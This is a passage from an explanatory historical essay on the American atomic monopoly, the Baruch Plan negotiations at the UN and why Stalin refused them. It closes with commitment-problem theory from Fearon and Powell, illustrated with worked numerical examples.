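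Truman seems to have been willing to use the bomb in a war that the Soviet Union started, but not to start one himself. In July 1948 he told the head of the Atomic Energy Commission that the bomb killed women and children and was not an ordinary military weapon, but two months later he assured Forrestal that he would use it if he had to.

### How long would the monopoly last?

People who favoured a preventive war needed to know how long the monopoly would last, and forecasts varied widely. In 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime research, warned that any country with good scientific resources could match the United States in three or four years. In 1945 Groves thought the Soviet Union might take as long as 20 years, because he believed it lacked good uranium ore and the skilled industry to make complicated equipment.

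Bush and Conant were nearly right. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. (Wu gives 23 September, the day Truman announced it.) Spies had helped, and Soviet geologists had found usable ore in Central Asia and East Germany. In a paper dated 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test, the Central Intelligence Agency repeated its forecast of a Soviet bomb in mid-1953, or mid-1950 at the earliest.

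The United States kept its lead after the Soviet test. By common estimates, the Soviet Union had about five bombs in 1950 and did not have 50 until 1952, four years after the United States did. Its copies of the B-29 could reach American cities only on one-way flights. The American stockpile rose to 299 in 1950 and 841 in 1952, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. The United States was therefore better able to fight an atomic war in the first years after its monopoly ended than during most of the monopoly.

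### A missed chance for a singleton?

Bostrom used the United States in these years as an example of a power that might have created a singleton but did not. According to Dialogue Review, he thought it could have built up its arsenal and then threatened or attacked the Soviet Union to end the Soviet atomic programme, or used its monopoly to bargain for a world authority with sole control of atomic weapons.

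The attack would have been much harder than this suggests. Harmon and colleagues reported that the United States did not know enough about Soviet atomic sites to assign bombs to them, and found no evidence that raids on cities would destroy many of them by accident. TROJAN might have killed millions of people and left the Soviet bomb programme largely intact. To be sure of stopping the programme, the United States would have had to inspect or occupy the largest country in the world. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could have invaded Western Europe. This threat worked rather like a second-strike capability, even though the Soviet Union had no atomic bombs, because America's allies would have suffered the retaliation for an American attack.

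The best argument that the advantage was decisive is that the United States might have kept bombing beyond the first month of a war, until the Soviet state collapsed. The United States had about half of the world's manufacturing, and the Soviet Union could do little damage to it. In November 1948 the Atomic Energy Commission expected to have some 400 bombs within three years, according to *Notes for Chapter Eleven*, the source notes to Gregg Herken's history *Brotherhood of the Bomb*. The United States could probably have won such a war, but Western Europe would have been a battlefield. Victory would have removed its main rival without giving it control over everyone else.

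The second route, an agreement, had support in the United States. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes this as a rare case in which influential people in the country with the monopoly seriously considered giving it up. The Baruch Plan grew out of these people's efforts, but it needed Soviet consent, which the monopoly was not strong enough to compel. Even if the Soviet Union had agreed, the new authority would have governed atomic energy while states kept their armies. It would have become a singleton only if it could also stop those states from defying it.

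From 1945 to 1948 the United States had at most a few dozen atomic bombs. These were probably too few to dominate the world, so an American leader who wanted to do so would have had to wait. Weakness is therefore a more plausible main reason than restraint for the absence of an American singleton in those years.

But such a leader would presumably have built more bombs in the meantime. Truman let the armed forces shrink, did not officially learn the size of the stockpile until 1947 and made no serious effort to expand the bomber force before the end of that year. Technical problems, including trouble with the plutonium reactors, also slowed production, so he could not have had hundreds of bombs immediately. Still, the arsenal was small partly because the government was not trying to dominate anyone. American war aims, which Harmon and colleagues reproduced, were to end Soviet control of other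 countries and leave any remaining Communist state too weak to threaten its neighbours, not to establish permanent American rule over the world.

The early 1950s are a better test of restraint. The arsenal was growing quickly, American soldiers were fighting Soviet allies in Korea, and Truman still refused to attack the Soviet Union. But by then Soviet bombers could have dropped atomic bombs on Britain and other American allies, so it is hard to tell how much of his refusal was restraint and how much was fear of retaliation.

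## What did the Baruch Plan offer, and how did the negotiations go?

The United States offered to end its atomic monopoly by handing all dangerous work on atomic energy to an international authority, but it would give up its bombs only once that authority was working. The Soviet Union wanted all atomic bombs banned and destroyed first. The two governments argued at the United Nations for more than three years and never agreed.

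Stages and the veto had both shaped the talks before they began. At a meeting in Moscow in December 1945, the United States insisted that a new UN commission on atomic energy proceed by stages. In return, the Soviet Union got the commission placed under the Security Council, where Soviet diplomats had a veto. The General Assembly created the commission on 24 January 1946. Its twelve members were the eleven countries then on the Security Council and Canada.

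### The Acheson–Lilienthal Report

The United States still needed a plan to put to the commission. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, gave most of the work to five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government agency that built dams and power stations. The group included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, set out their plan in March.

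The consultants thought that letting each country develop atomic energy for itself, with inspectors checking that nobody made bombs, would fail, for reasons that Wu summarises. Making fuel for a power station and making explosive for a bomb involve mostly the same steps, so inspectors would often have to judge what a plant's owners intended. They would also have to watch every step from the mine onwards, because someone could divert material at any of them. This would take many foreign inspectors, whom the consultants expected Americans to resent as much as anyone else. The inspectors would need to know as much as the engineers they were watching, and few good scientists would want to do police work. Above all, a country that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a reason to start its own secret programme.

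The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would do all the dangerous work itself. It would own the uranium and thorium mines, the plants that separated uranium and the reactors that made plutonium. A country would break the treaty just by running such a plant, so inspectors would not have to establish what it was for. The Authority would also do its own research, to attract good scientists and to stay ahead of anyone who tried to cheat.

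Countries and companies could still do "safe" work under licence, such as running small research reactors and producing radioactive materials for medicine. The consultants also classed some power reactors as safe, because they believed that fuel could be "denatured", or mixed with a hard-to-remove substance that made it useless for bombs. They warned that new discoveries might change which activities were safe and which were dangerous. Wu noted in 1972 that nobody had yet shown that denaturing worked in practice. Without denaturing, the Authority would presumably have had to run most power reactors too, leaving much less for national programmes.

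Any country that hosted the Authority's plants could seize them. The consultants proposed spreading plants and stockpiles around the world so that no country had too large a share. According to Atomic Archive's text of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a seizure would then clearly signal warlike intent, and other countries could respond by going to war at once or taking over the plants on their own soil. The consultants thought a country would need about a year after a seizure to make enough bombs to be a serious threat. If others took over comparable plants a month later, the first country's lead would be only about a month.

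This balance would exist only at the end of the process, because all the large plants operating in 1946 were in the United States. If the scheme collapsed while the Authority was still building plants elsewhere, the United States would be far ahead. The consultants cited this to reassure American readers.

They had not wanted to write about the transition, since a timetable might look like distrust of the Soviet Union, but Acheson's committee insisted. One of its members, Vannevar Bush, pointed out that giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviet Union, with its larger army, in the stronger position. In the final version, the Authority would take control of raw materials first, then production plants and finally explosives. The United States would release its knowledge in parallel, with the design of the bomb last. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might shorten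 a five-year effort to build atomic weapons by up to a year.

In its covering letter, the committee wrote that the United States would have to stop making bombs at some stage, but it deliberately left open whether this should happen at the outset or later.

### What Baruch changed

Two days after the consultants finished, Truman appointed Bernard Baruch to represent the United States on the UN commission. Baruch was a 75-year-old financier who had advised presidents of both parties, and Truman's government hoped his standing would reassure Congress. He did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas, and he changed the plan in several ways before presenting it.

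His largest addition was punishment. The consultants had designed what was essentially a warning system: if a country seized a plant, the others would know in time to act, but the plan did not commit them to anything. Baruch thought that the warning might be as short as three months and that a warning alone was not enough. In his speech of 14 June 1946, he asked for a treaty with swift and certain penalties for five offences:

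- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally
- possessing or separating material suitable for a bomb
- seizing the Authority's property
- interfering with its work
- running dangerous projects without its licence

Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could veto such penalties. Baruch proposed removing this veto for offences concerning atomic energy and keeping it for everything else.

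This was a reversal for the United States, which had wanted a veto in 1945 partly so that the United Nations could not send American troops to war without American consent. Security Council decisions then needed seven of eleven votes, so without the veto any seven members could have authorised action against the Soviet Union or, in principle, the United States.

Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed the penalties as unworkable. Wu reports the views of three military chiefs, two of whom, Dwight Eisenhower and Chester Nimitz, also had doubts. Truman sided with Baruch. In July the American delegation suggested another way to punish violators. The UN Charter already allowed countries to defend themselves against armed attack, so the treaty could define an attack to include some of the preparations for one. Other countries could then have fought a violator even if the veto had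 stayed.

Baruch also weakened the proposal for international ownership. A mining engineer on his team doubted that anyone could manage all the world's uranium mines, and mining executives lobbied against the idea. Baruch therefore gave the Authority "dominion" over uranium and thorium, a deliberately loose word that allowed private or national mines under international control. But he was more explicit than the consultants in demanding that the Authority's staff be free to enter and leave every country. He also told the commission that the public had overestimated the value of denaturing.

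### When would the United States give up its bombs?

Baruch made American disarmament depend on three conditions. Countries had to agree on an adequate system of control, put it "into effective operation" and set up punishments for violations. The United States proposed that once they had done so, all manufacture of atomic bombs would stop, existing bombs would be "disposed of pursuant to the terms of the treaty", and the Authority would have full information on how to make them.

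Baruch's version was firmer than the consultants' plan, under which the United States might have stopped making bombs on the first day. His version let the country continue making them until the control system was working. He added that everything was subject to American constitutional processes, which for a treaty meant the consent of two thirds of the Senate.

Baruch gave no date or maximum length for the transition. He did not say who would decide whether control was adequate, or at which stage the bombs would be disposed of. He left the stages to the charter that would create the Authority. In a memorandum submitted on 2 July, his delegation said that the charter should also specify when atomic weapons would become illegal, but did not propose a time. That month Truman wrote to Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm against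 it.

As the commission later used the phrase, "disposed of" meant taking the bombs apart and putting their nuclear fuel to peaceful use. The consultants had not planned for the Authority to hold bombs of its own, though Baruch wanted it to have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. Under his plan, nobody would have a ready atomic bomb, and the Authority would know more than anyone else about how to make one.

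### Gromyko's counterproposal

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied five days later with a *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* based on atomic energy. Countries that signed would promise never to use, make or keep atomic weapons. They would destroy all existing ones within three months and pass laws to punish anyone who broke the ban.

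Gromyko proposed to deal with control separately. One new committee would work on exchanging scientific information, and another would study how to make sure countries kept to the ban. He did not describe the control system that might result, and he rejected any change to the veto. At the end of July, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he denied that his plan relied only on national punishment and said that the Security Council could impose sanctions. But any permanent member, including the Soviet Union, could have vetoed those sanctions.

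| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Order of steps | Treaty, then control in stages, then an end to American bombs | Ban and destruction of bombs within three months, then a control system still to be designed |
| Ownership | The Authority runs all dangerous plants and has "dominion" over uranium and thorium | States keep their mines and plants |
| Inspection | The Authority's staff can enter every country | No details in June 1946 |
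| Punishment | Penalties fixed by treaty, with no veto | National laws, plus Security Council sanctions subject to the veto |
| Who is exposed at first | Countries without bombs, which open their territory and give up their own programmes while the United States stays armed | The United States, which gives up its bombs before anyone can look for secret programmes elsewhere |
| Who is exposed later | The United States, once it has shared its knowledge and given up its bombs, and any country that has few of the Authority's plants | Everyone, if countries never agree on control or if someone vetoes sanctions |

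If the United States had withdrawn during the early stages of Baruch's plan, it would still have had its bombs and plants, while the Soviet Union would already have revealed information about its uranium and lost time on its own bomb programme.

Gromyko's plan required the United States to take the first risk, but it would also have left other countries unsure whether they were safe. The number of American bombs was secret, so no other country could have checked that the United States had destroyed them all. The United States would also have kept its bomb plants and engineers, so it could have made new bombs sooner than any other country could make its first. It would have lost more in Europe, where it relied on the bomb to offset the Soviet army.

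### The talks from June to December 1946

On 1 July, less than three weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States dropped an atomic bomb on a fleet of old warships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, and on 25 July it exploded another there under water. The navy had planned the tests before the talks began, to find out how well ships could survive atomic attack, and the countries on the UN commission sent observers. *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, wrote that the tests undermined belief in American talk of atomic disarmament. The tests were consistent with Baruch's proposal, which let the United States keep making bombs until international control was working, but they showed the other delegates that the United States would still be armed with atomic bombs in the meantime.

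In late July Gromyko told the commission's main working committee that the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals, either as a whole or in part. The delegates then turned to technical questions and waited for a report from a committee of scientists.

The scientists reported at the start of October that they saw no basis in the available facts for supposing that effective control was technologically impossible. They had identified the points where someone might divert material, but they did not recommend particular safeguards or consider politics. Most of their information came from the United States, and the Soviet member called the conclusions hypothetical because the information was incomplete.

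Molotov moved part of the argument to the General Assembly that autumn by proposing a general reduction of armaments. The Assembly unanimously approved a resolution on the subject on 14 December. By then the atomic commission had set itself a deadline of 31 December to report to the Security Council. Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands were due to leave the Council, and therefore the commission, that day.

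The draft report largely followed the American proposals. A version of the findings that Gromyko sent to Moscow on 19 December, now published by the Wilson Center (1946), treated a ban on atomic weapons as essential to a control system but not sufficient by itself. The next day Gromyko refused to discuss the draft. Poland took part but argued that a report was useless until the permanent members agreed on principles. According to the letter accompanying the draft in the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946), the delegates still disagreed about whether to state that no violator could escape punishment "by veto or otherwise".

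The commission adopted the report on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The ten were the United States, Britain, France, China, Canada, Australia, Brazil, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands. That morning, according to a press report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, Gromyko had again called for an early ban.

The report addressed a point Baruch had left open by recommending that the commission itself supervise the transition and decide when each stage was complete. Because the commission decided by majority vote, the United States could not formally have delayed the next stage on its own. But it had just won a vote by ten to none, so the Soviet Union had little reason to expect the majority to overrule the United States.

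### From stalemate to dissolution

The vote was not binding. No country had a veto in the commission, but the commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union did have one. Baruch resigned a few days after the vote. In March 1947 the Council sent the question back to the commission.

In June 1947 the Soviet Union offered more detail, proposing an international body that would inspect declared mines and plants periodically but not station inspectors in them permanently. An earlier Soviet amendment had allowed this body to take some decisions by majority vote, a concession that Wu suggests the United States might have explored. The other members wanted much more than visits to declared sites, and they thought the inspection proposals too weak, especially because they included almost nothing about finding secret plants.

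The majority also worked out its own plan in more detail. In a second report, in September 1947, the commission described the Authority as a trustee for all the countries that signed the treaty. To prevent the Authority from favouring one country, the treaty itself would set the principles for distributing plants and stockpiles. The report contained 21 proposals on the Authority's powers of inspection and their limits, including when its staff would need a warrant. Ten members voted for the report, Poland abstained and the Soviet Union voted against.

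The commission could not even agree on what "destruction" meant. The Soviet Union wanted the first report to call for the destruction of all finished and unfinished bombs, although it agreed that the nuclear fuel inside them should not be destroyed. The American delegate replied that the fuel was the real danger, because whoever held it could make new bombs. The Soviet delegate would not discuss control of the fuel separately from destruction of the bombs.

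In May 1948 the commission reported that it had reached an impasse and asked to suspend its work. The Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution approving the commission's three reports. In November the General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but its vote was not binding.

In the autumn of 1948 the Soviet Union proposed that a ban on atomic weapons and a control treaty take effect at the same time, dropping its demand that the United States disarm before any control existed. The disputes over ownership, inspection and the veto remained. The majority still wanted the Authority to own dangerous plants and thought periodic inspection was not enough.

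The commission stopped meeting in the summer of 1949, shortly before the first Soviet atomic test. On 11 January 1952 the General Assembly dissolved it and gave its work to a new Disarmament Commission, which would also cover conventional weapons. The next day the Soviet Union again proposed that a ban and a control system take effect at the same time, but insisted that inspectors not interfere in countries' internal affairs. By then the Soviet Union had tested three atomic bombs, and Britain was preparing to test its first.

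## Why did the Soviet Union refuse?

Stalin had probably decided to build his own bomb whatever the United States offered. The Baruch Plan's terms gave him further reasons to refuse, but historians disagree about how much those terms mattered. Their explanations overlap because fear of the American monopoly was itself a reason to want a bomb.

The Soviet evidence is much thinner than the American. The Cold War International History Project's *Soviet Nuclear History* (1994) explains that earlier studies of Soviet nuclear forces relied mainly on American data and Soviet leaders' public statements. Russian archives have since released some internal documents. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (2020), the historian David Holloway discusses cables between Stalin and Molotov. Most date from the last three months of 1946 and deal with how to present the Soviet position,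 not with whether to accept the American plan.

### Fear of the American monopoly

In public, Soviet officials complained most about the transition to international control. In its first detailed attack on the plan, *Pravda* asked why the Americans could go on producing bombs for most of that period. On 29 October 1946 Molotov told the General Assembly that the plan was a device for keeping the American monopoly. He warned that the other side might answer with "atomic bombs, and perhaps something else".

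Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, made much the same criticism in a letter to Truman that July, which Zaidi and Dafoe quote. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only "two cards" to play: American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium and thorium. The United States was asking to see both at once before deciding whether to continue the game. Meanwhile it would keep its own bombs, factories, long-range aircraft and bases around the world.

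Yet refusing the plan left the monopoly in place. If Stalin mainly wanted to end it, he needed another way, and he expected to have one. In September 1946 he told Alexander Werth, a British journalist, that the monopoly "cannot last long". His diplomats also made little effort that year to negotiate a shorter or fairer transition, although Baruch had left its stages open.

### A Western majority

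Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, thought that any international control body would probably be American in practice. The lopsided votes in the commission and the General Assembly support his view. Soviet diplomats had insisted that the commission report to the Security Council because they expected even less sympathy in the Assembly. In his October speech, Molotov described Baruch's philosophy as limitless expansion and world domination, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive.

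The veto, however, would have given the Soviet Union little protection from punishment. Acheson, Wallace and the journalist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever the Security Council decided. A veto in the Council also would not have stopped the Authority from making everyday decisions the Soviet Union disliked, such as where to build a reactor. The Soviet Union accepted majority votes on some matters for the weaker control body it proposed. It seems to have objected less to majority voting than to a hostile majority with real power over its industry.

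Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that Baruch left himself little room to compromise by telling Americans how important it was to remove the veto. He never dropped the demand, so nobody learned whether the Soviet Union would have given something in return.

### Inspection of a closed country

Inspectors would have learned where the Soviet atomic plants were. Harmon and colleagues found that American planners lacked this information. Inspection could therefore have made a preventive attack much easier. Inspection also threatened a government that allowed its citizens little contact with foreigners and used prisoners to build atomic plants.

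Stalin did, however, secretly approve a form of inspection. Molotov's draft proposal for the General Assembly, which he sent to Stalin in *Cable Nos. 97-98* (1946), called for a ban on atomic weapons and did not mention inspectors. Eleven days later, in *Cable No. 198* (1946), he reported that the American press was "bombarding" the Soviet plan for leaving out international control, and suggested adding "special inspection bodies" within the Security Council system. Stalin agreed, writing in *Incoming Cable No. 2030* (1946) that control of an atomic ban "can and should be constant".

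These messages were secret, so Stalin was not writing for a foreign audience, but much of what he wrote was about how to impress one. On 12 October, Skobeltsyn had warned Molotov and Lavrenti Beria, who ran the Soviet bomb project, that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. On 28 October, Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary and that the Soviet Union had no atomic bomb (UPI 1946). In his cable of 9 November, he proposed attaching an American text on inspection to the Soviet proposal so that the combined document could pass as "Russian-American". He also remarked that checking on conventional forces after countries had reduced them would be "not to our advantage".

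The cables show that Stalin would accept inspection in principle, but only through a Council in which he had a veto. The periodic visits that the Soviet Union offered in 1947 would have done little to uncover a secret plant. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any arrangement that would have given the United States enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

### Stalin's own bomb

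Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. In *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008), which draws on Soviet and American archives, Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko found that Stalin called the bomb "problem No. 1" and committed unprecedented resources to it, according to a review by Bischof (2010), *The Nuclear Age*. Late in 1945 he took the advice of Maxim Litvinov, a relatively moderate diplomat, and made some concessions on international control. Craig and Radchenko think he was only pretending to cooperate, since he could use the Soviet veto to stop anything he disliked. Work on the bomb did not slow during the talks. On 25 December 1946, five days before the UN commission voted, Soviet physicists started their first reactor.

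Forty years later Gromyko, who had presented the Soviet case, said he had no doubt that Stalin would have insisted on building a Soviet bomb. He is an important witness, but he was recalling the views of a leader who gave his diplomats little freedom. Holloway also quotes his next sentence, in which he said Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. So Stalin may have wanted a bomb whatever the Americans did, or because he was sure they would keep theirs.

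A weapons programme does not prove that a government would never trade it away, since the United States also kept making bombs while it negotiated. Soviet boasts are even weaker evidence. In November 1945 Molotov promised that his country would have atomic energy "and many other things, too", which some in the West took as a threat. *Russia and Atomic Energy* (1945), a letter to The Spectator, pointed out that he had said it in a passage about peaceful reconstruction. Time's *Atomic Age* reported that two years later Molotov declared that the bomb had long ceased to be a secret, but the first Soviet test was still 21 months away.

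No known evidence shows that Stalin considered what he would want in return for stopping the Soviet bomb programme. In Washington, Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had urged Truman in September 1945 to approach the Soviet Union directly about controlling the bomb. A 2009 Times Higher Education review of Craig and Radchenko's *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* concludes that there were "no Henry Stimsons in Moscow". More documents could change this conclusion. For now, Stalin's determination to have a bomb is the best-supported explanation, because it rests on what he did throughout the talks as well as on what people said.

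### Did Washington want an agreement?

Craig and Radchenko are just as sceptical about the Americans. Bischof quotes them as writing that the Baruch Plan was "never meant to be a serious proposal" that the Soviet Union might accept. Zaidi and Dafoe similarly conclude that by mid-1946 Truman's government had given up hope of international control and was negotiating for propaganda. Baruch and his advisers thought their plan was the most that the United States could safely offer. If the plan failed, they expected the United States to stay ahead in atomic weapons for decades, and they wanted the public to blame the Soviet Union.

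Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon* (1980), which Zaidi and Dafoe consider the most detailed and reliable history of these events, helps explain this confidence. Many American officials believed that there was an atomic secret and that they could keep it for a long time. Groves encouraged this belief with his 20-year forecast, which critics could not easily challenge because he controlled much of the information. Officials who expected the United States to stay ahead for 20 years had little reason to take risks for an agreement.

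Other Americans were sincere. The consultants behind the Acheson–Lilienthal Report believed that their plan could work, and Oppenheimer hoped for an agreement for some time. By mid-1947 he too had given up, and he asked Frederick Osborn, Baruch's successor, to withdraw the United States from the talks. In November 1946 the American ambassador in Moscow told a Soviet deputy foreign minister that Truman was interested in atomic control, according to the minister's report to Stalin (Dekanozov 1946). The ambassador could have said this whether or not it was true, so it is weak evidence of what Truman would have conceded.

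American insincerity would explain the hard terms, but not why Stalin rejected them. If he thought Truman was bluffing, he could have accepted the plan in principle and left the US Senate to decide whether to give up the bomb. A Senate refusal would have embarrassed the United States. Stalin may have feared that the Senate would agree, or that accepting even tentatively would bring demands for information. Historians also think the Soviet government did not expect the United States to accept Gromyko's plan and proposed it partly for propaganda.

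The American historian Barton Bernstein was more even-handed in a 1974 article, arguing that neither country was prepared to take the risks that the other required for an agreement. His argument does not depend on whether Baruch was sincere. Even if both negotiators had been honest, the American would still have wanted proof that the Soviet Union had no secret plants before he gave up the bomb, and the Soviet negotiator would still have worried about what the inspectors might see.

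### Europe, Iran and the spies

The talks took place while the wartime alliance was breaking up. The United States and the Soviet Union were quarrelling over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran. Truman had also ended Lend-Lease, the American programme of wartime aid, soon after Germany surrendered, which may have made Soviet leaders less willing to cooperate.

In February 1946, the public learned that Soviet spies in Canada had been collecting atomic information. Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had exposed them when he defected the previous September. Craig and Radchenko argue that the scandal made it politically impossible for Truman to support any plan that relied on trusting the Soviet Union. They suspect FBI director J. Edgar Hoover leaked the story to stop international control. Historians disagree about how much espionage changed American policy, and Zaidi and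 Dafoe cite Herken among those who doubt it mattered much.

Espionage may also have made the plan less attractive to Stalin. Klaus Fuchs had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, so Stalin would have had to open his country to inspectors in return for information he already largely had.

General distrust cannot be the whole explanation, because in late 1946 the same governments agreed on the terms of peace treaties with Italy, Romania, Bulgaria and Hungary. Distrust was a greater obstacle to atomic control because they could tolerate some cheating on those treaties, but an enemy with a secret stock of atomic bombs might be fatal. According to Times Higher Education, Craig and Radchenko conclude that neither side could accept even a 1 per cent chance that the other would cheat.

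### Would different terms have worked?

If one explanation were sufficient on its own, removing that obstacle should have brought Soviet agreement. The later talks provide a few partial tests.

| Supposed main reason | Change that should have helped | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| American monopoly during the transition | A ban and controls that start together | The Soviet Union proposed this in 1948 but still rejected international ownership and continuous inspection |
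| Western majority | Keeping the veto over punishments | The United States never offered this |
| Fear of inspection | Visits to declared sites only | The Soviet Union proposed this in 1947, and the majority thought it too weak |
| Stalin's wish for a bomb | Nothing short of letting him have one | Soviet work on the bomb continued throughout |
| American insincerity | A more generous American offer | The United States never made one |
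| Wider distrust | A settlement in Europe and Asia first | Relations grew worse |

If the monopoly had been the main obstacle, the Soviet Union should have become more willing to accept intrusive control after the monopoly ended in 1949. But in January 1952 it was still insisting that inspectors must not interfere in a country's internal affairs. This is not a clean test, because by then the Soviet Union also had bombs to give up and its allies were fighting American troops in Korea. Still, it suggests that the order of the steps mattered less than Soviet speeches implied.

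However, one draft directive to Soviet diplomats, from November 1948 and in the Wilson Center collection, treats quotas for atomic production as useless without a ban on atomic weapons. Since these were internal instructions, Soviet demands for American disarmament were probably at least partly sincere.

Even simultaneous steps would not have been equal. The United States could have dismantled its few dozen bombs in weeks, whereas setting up the Authority and searching the Soviet Union would have taken years. If both processes had begun on the same day, the United States might have finished disarming long before it knew whether the Soviet Union was hiding anything. If the United States had instead kept its bombs until the search was complete, the Soviet Union would have faced the same transition it had rejected.

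Stalin would probably have rejected the Acheson–Lilienthal version too because, on Craig and Radchenko's account, he would have rejected any plan that gave atomic weapons to an international authority. He would have found this version harder to attack in public, because it lacked Baruch's penalties and left the veto unchanged. But it still put foreign staff in charge of Soviet uranium mines and ruled out a Soviet bomb.

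Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that removing any one cause would not have prevented it. They doubt that clearer or better-informed policymaking would have been enough. The alternatives they consider are remote. The Soviet Union might have accepted a junior position in the world, the two countries might have had equal forces or fewer conflicting interests, or leaders might have been far more afraid of an arms race. The United States might also have stopped the Soviet programme by force.

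The historian Vladislav Zubok has suggested that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in the autumn of 1945. If he is right, several causes of the refusal were not independent, which complicates the idea that it was overdetermined. Stalin's suspicion of inspectors, his dislike of a Western majority and his desire for a bomb might all have weakened together under another leader. It is more convincing to say only that no change the United States was likely to make to its offer would have been enough while Stalin ruled.

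Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that they focus on the United States because historians have written much less about the Soviet side. As a result, their conclusion is least certain about Stalin, although it depends on him more than on anyone else.

### How far the lesson reaches

A summary by the Carnegie Endowment (2005) gives two reasons for Stalin's refusal of the Baruch Plan. The plan limited Soviet sovereignty, and it might have locked in a disadvantage. Only the second reason is about asymmetric control, in which one party keeps a critical technology, or the power to decide about it, while the others accept restrictions. Even a perfectly equal plan would have sent foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union and taken its uranium mines out of national control. The refusal alone therefore doesn't prove that rivals reject asymmetric control, though people often cite it as proof.

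The refusal is also a single case, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that one large shock could have led to a different result. They recommend learning mainly from how the people involved formed their beliefs and made decisions, rather than from the outcome. On that approach, the best-supported lesson is that a powerful rival is unlikely to accept unequal terms if it expects to build the technology within a few years, has an army to protect it in the meantime and fears what inspectors would find. The case gives little guidance about a weaker rival, or one that doubts it can catch up. It also doesn't show that Stalin would have accepted equal terms, since nobody found terms that both sides considered equal.

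The United States and nine other countries, most of the UN commission, voted for the unequal plan in December 1946. None of the nine had atomic bombs, and the plan would have required them to give up any chance of making their own while the United States was still armed. But most were American allies or depended on American help, and the vote did not commit them to anything. In January 1947 Britain, one of the nine, secretly decided to build a bomb.

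## Why do rivals distrust a promise of restraint, and when do they accept unequal terms?

Rivals distrust a promise of restraint when the side making it will later be strong enough to break it and will gain by doing so. States have accepted unequal terms, sometimes for decades, when the inequality did not endanger them or when refusing would have left them further behind.

### Why a rising state's promises are hard to believe

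A commitment problem arises when a deal would benefit both sides but one will have reason to break it later, and both know this. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) showed how such a problem could lead to war even between states that understood each other perfectly. War is costly, so some division of whatever two states are disputing should leave both better off than fighting, but under anarchy nobody can hold them to it.

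Suppose two equally strong states divide one unit of wealth every year. (The figures in this example and the later ones are illustrative.) Both value next year's wealth at 0.9 of this year's, the following year's at 0.81, and so on, so all present and future wealth is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. One of the states is sure to decline. If it fights now, it has an even chance of winning everything, which is worth 5 minus the costs of war. If it waits, its share will fall to a tenth next year and stay there. Even if the rising state concedes the whole unit this year, waiting is worth at most:

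1 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 10) = 1.9

If war would inflict losses of 1 on the declining state, fighting is worth 4, so it attacks. If the losses would be 3.5, fighting is worth only 1.5, so it waits. Attacking and waiting are worth the same to it when the losses would be 3.1.

When war costs 1, both states would be better off if they kept sharing the wealth equally for ever. The declining state would get 5 instead of 4, and the rising state would also avoid a war. But next year the rising state could demand nine tenths, and the declining state would be too weak to refuse. The declining state therefore attacks because, as Fearon puts it, it fears the peace it will have to accept, even if it does not expect anyone to attack it later.

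Fearon's example is 1914, when German leaders worried about the growth of the Russian army. Russia could have promised to leave Germany's ally Austria-Hungary alone in the Balkans, but once Russia was stronger, it would have been tempted to press Austria-Hungary, which would have had to give way. The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious, and thinks fear of Russia's growing strength made Germany more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself.

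The figure of 1.9 assumes that the declining state gets its tenth in every later year. In Fearon's own model, the rising state takes as much as it can without provoking a war. For the weakened state, a later war would be worth 1 minus its costs, so if those costs were 1 or more, the rising state could take everything. Waiting would then be worth only 1, and the declining state would fight even at a cost of 3.5.

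Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, lets the declining state make the offers instead. The rising state accepts any share at least as good as fighting. If war costs each side 1, a war next year would be worth 8 to the rising state, so it would accept 8 of the 10 and leave its rival 2. Waiting would therefore be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 to the declining state. That is still less than the 4 it would get by attacking now, so it attacks.

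Powell's general condition for war is that power shifts by more in one period than the two sides save by not fighting. In this example, the rising state could secure 4 by fighting now or 8 by fighting next year. The 8 is worth 7.2 today, so the shift is 3.2. Peace saves the two sides only 2, so the condition is met.

Speed matters because a rising state can concede only so much at a time. Suppose the fall to a tenth took four years instead of one, and the rising state conceded everything in each of those years. Waiting would be worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66, or about 4.1, so a declining state that expected 4 from war would wait.

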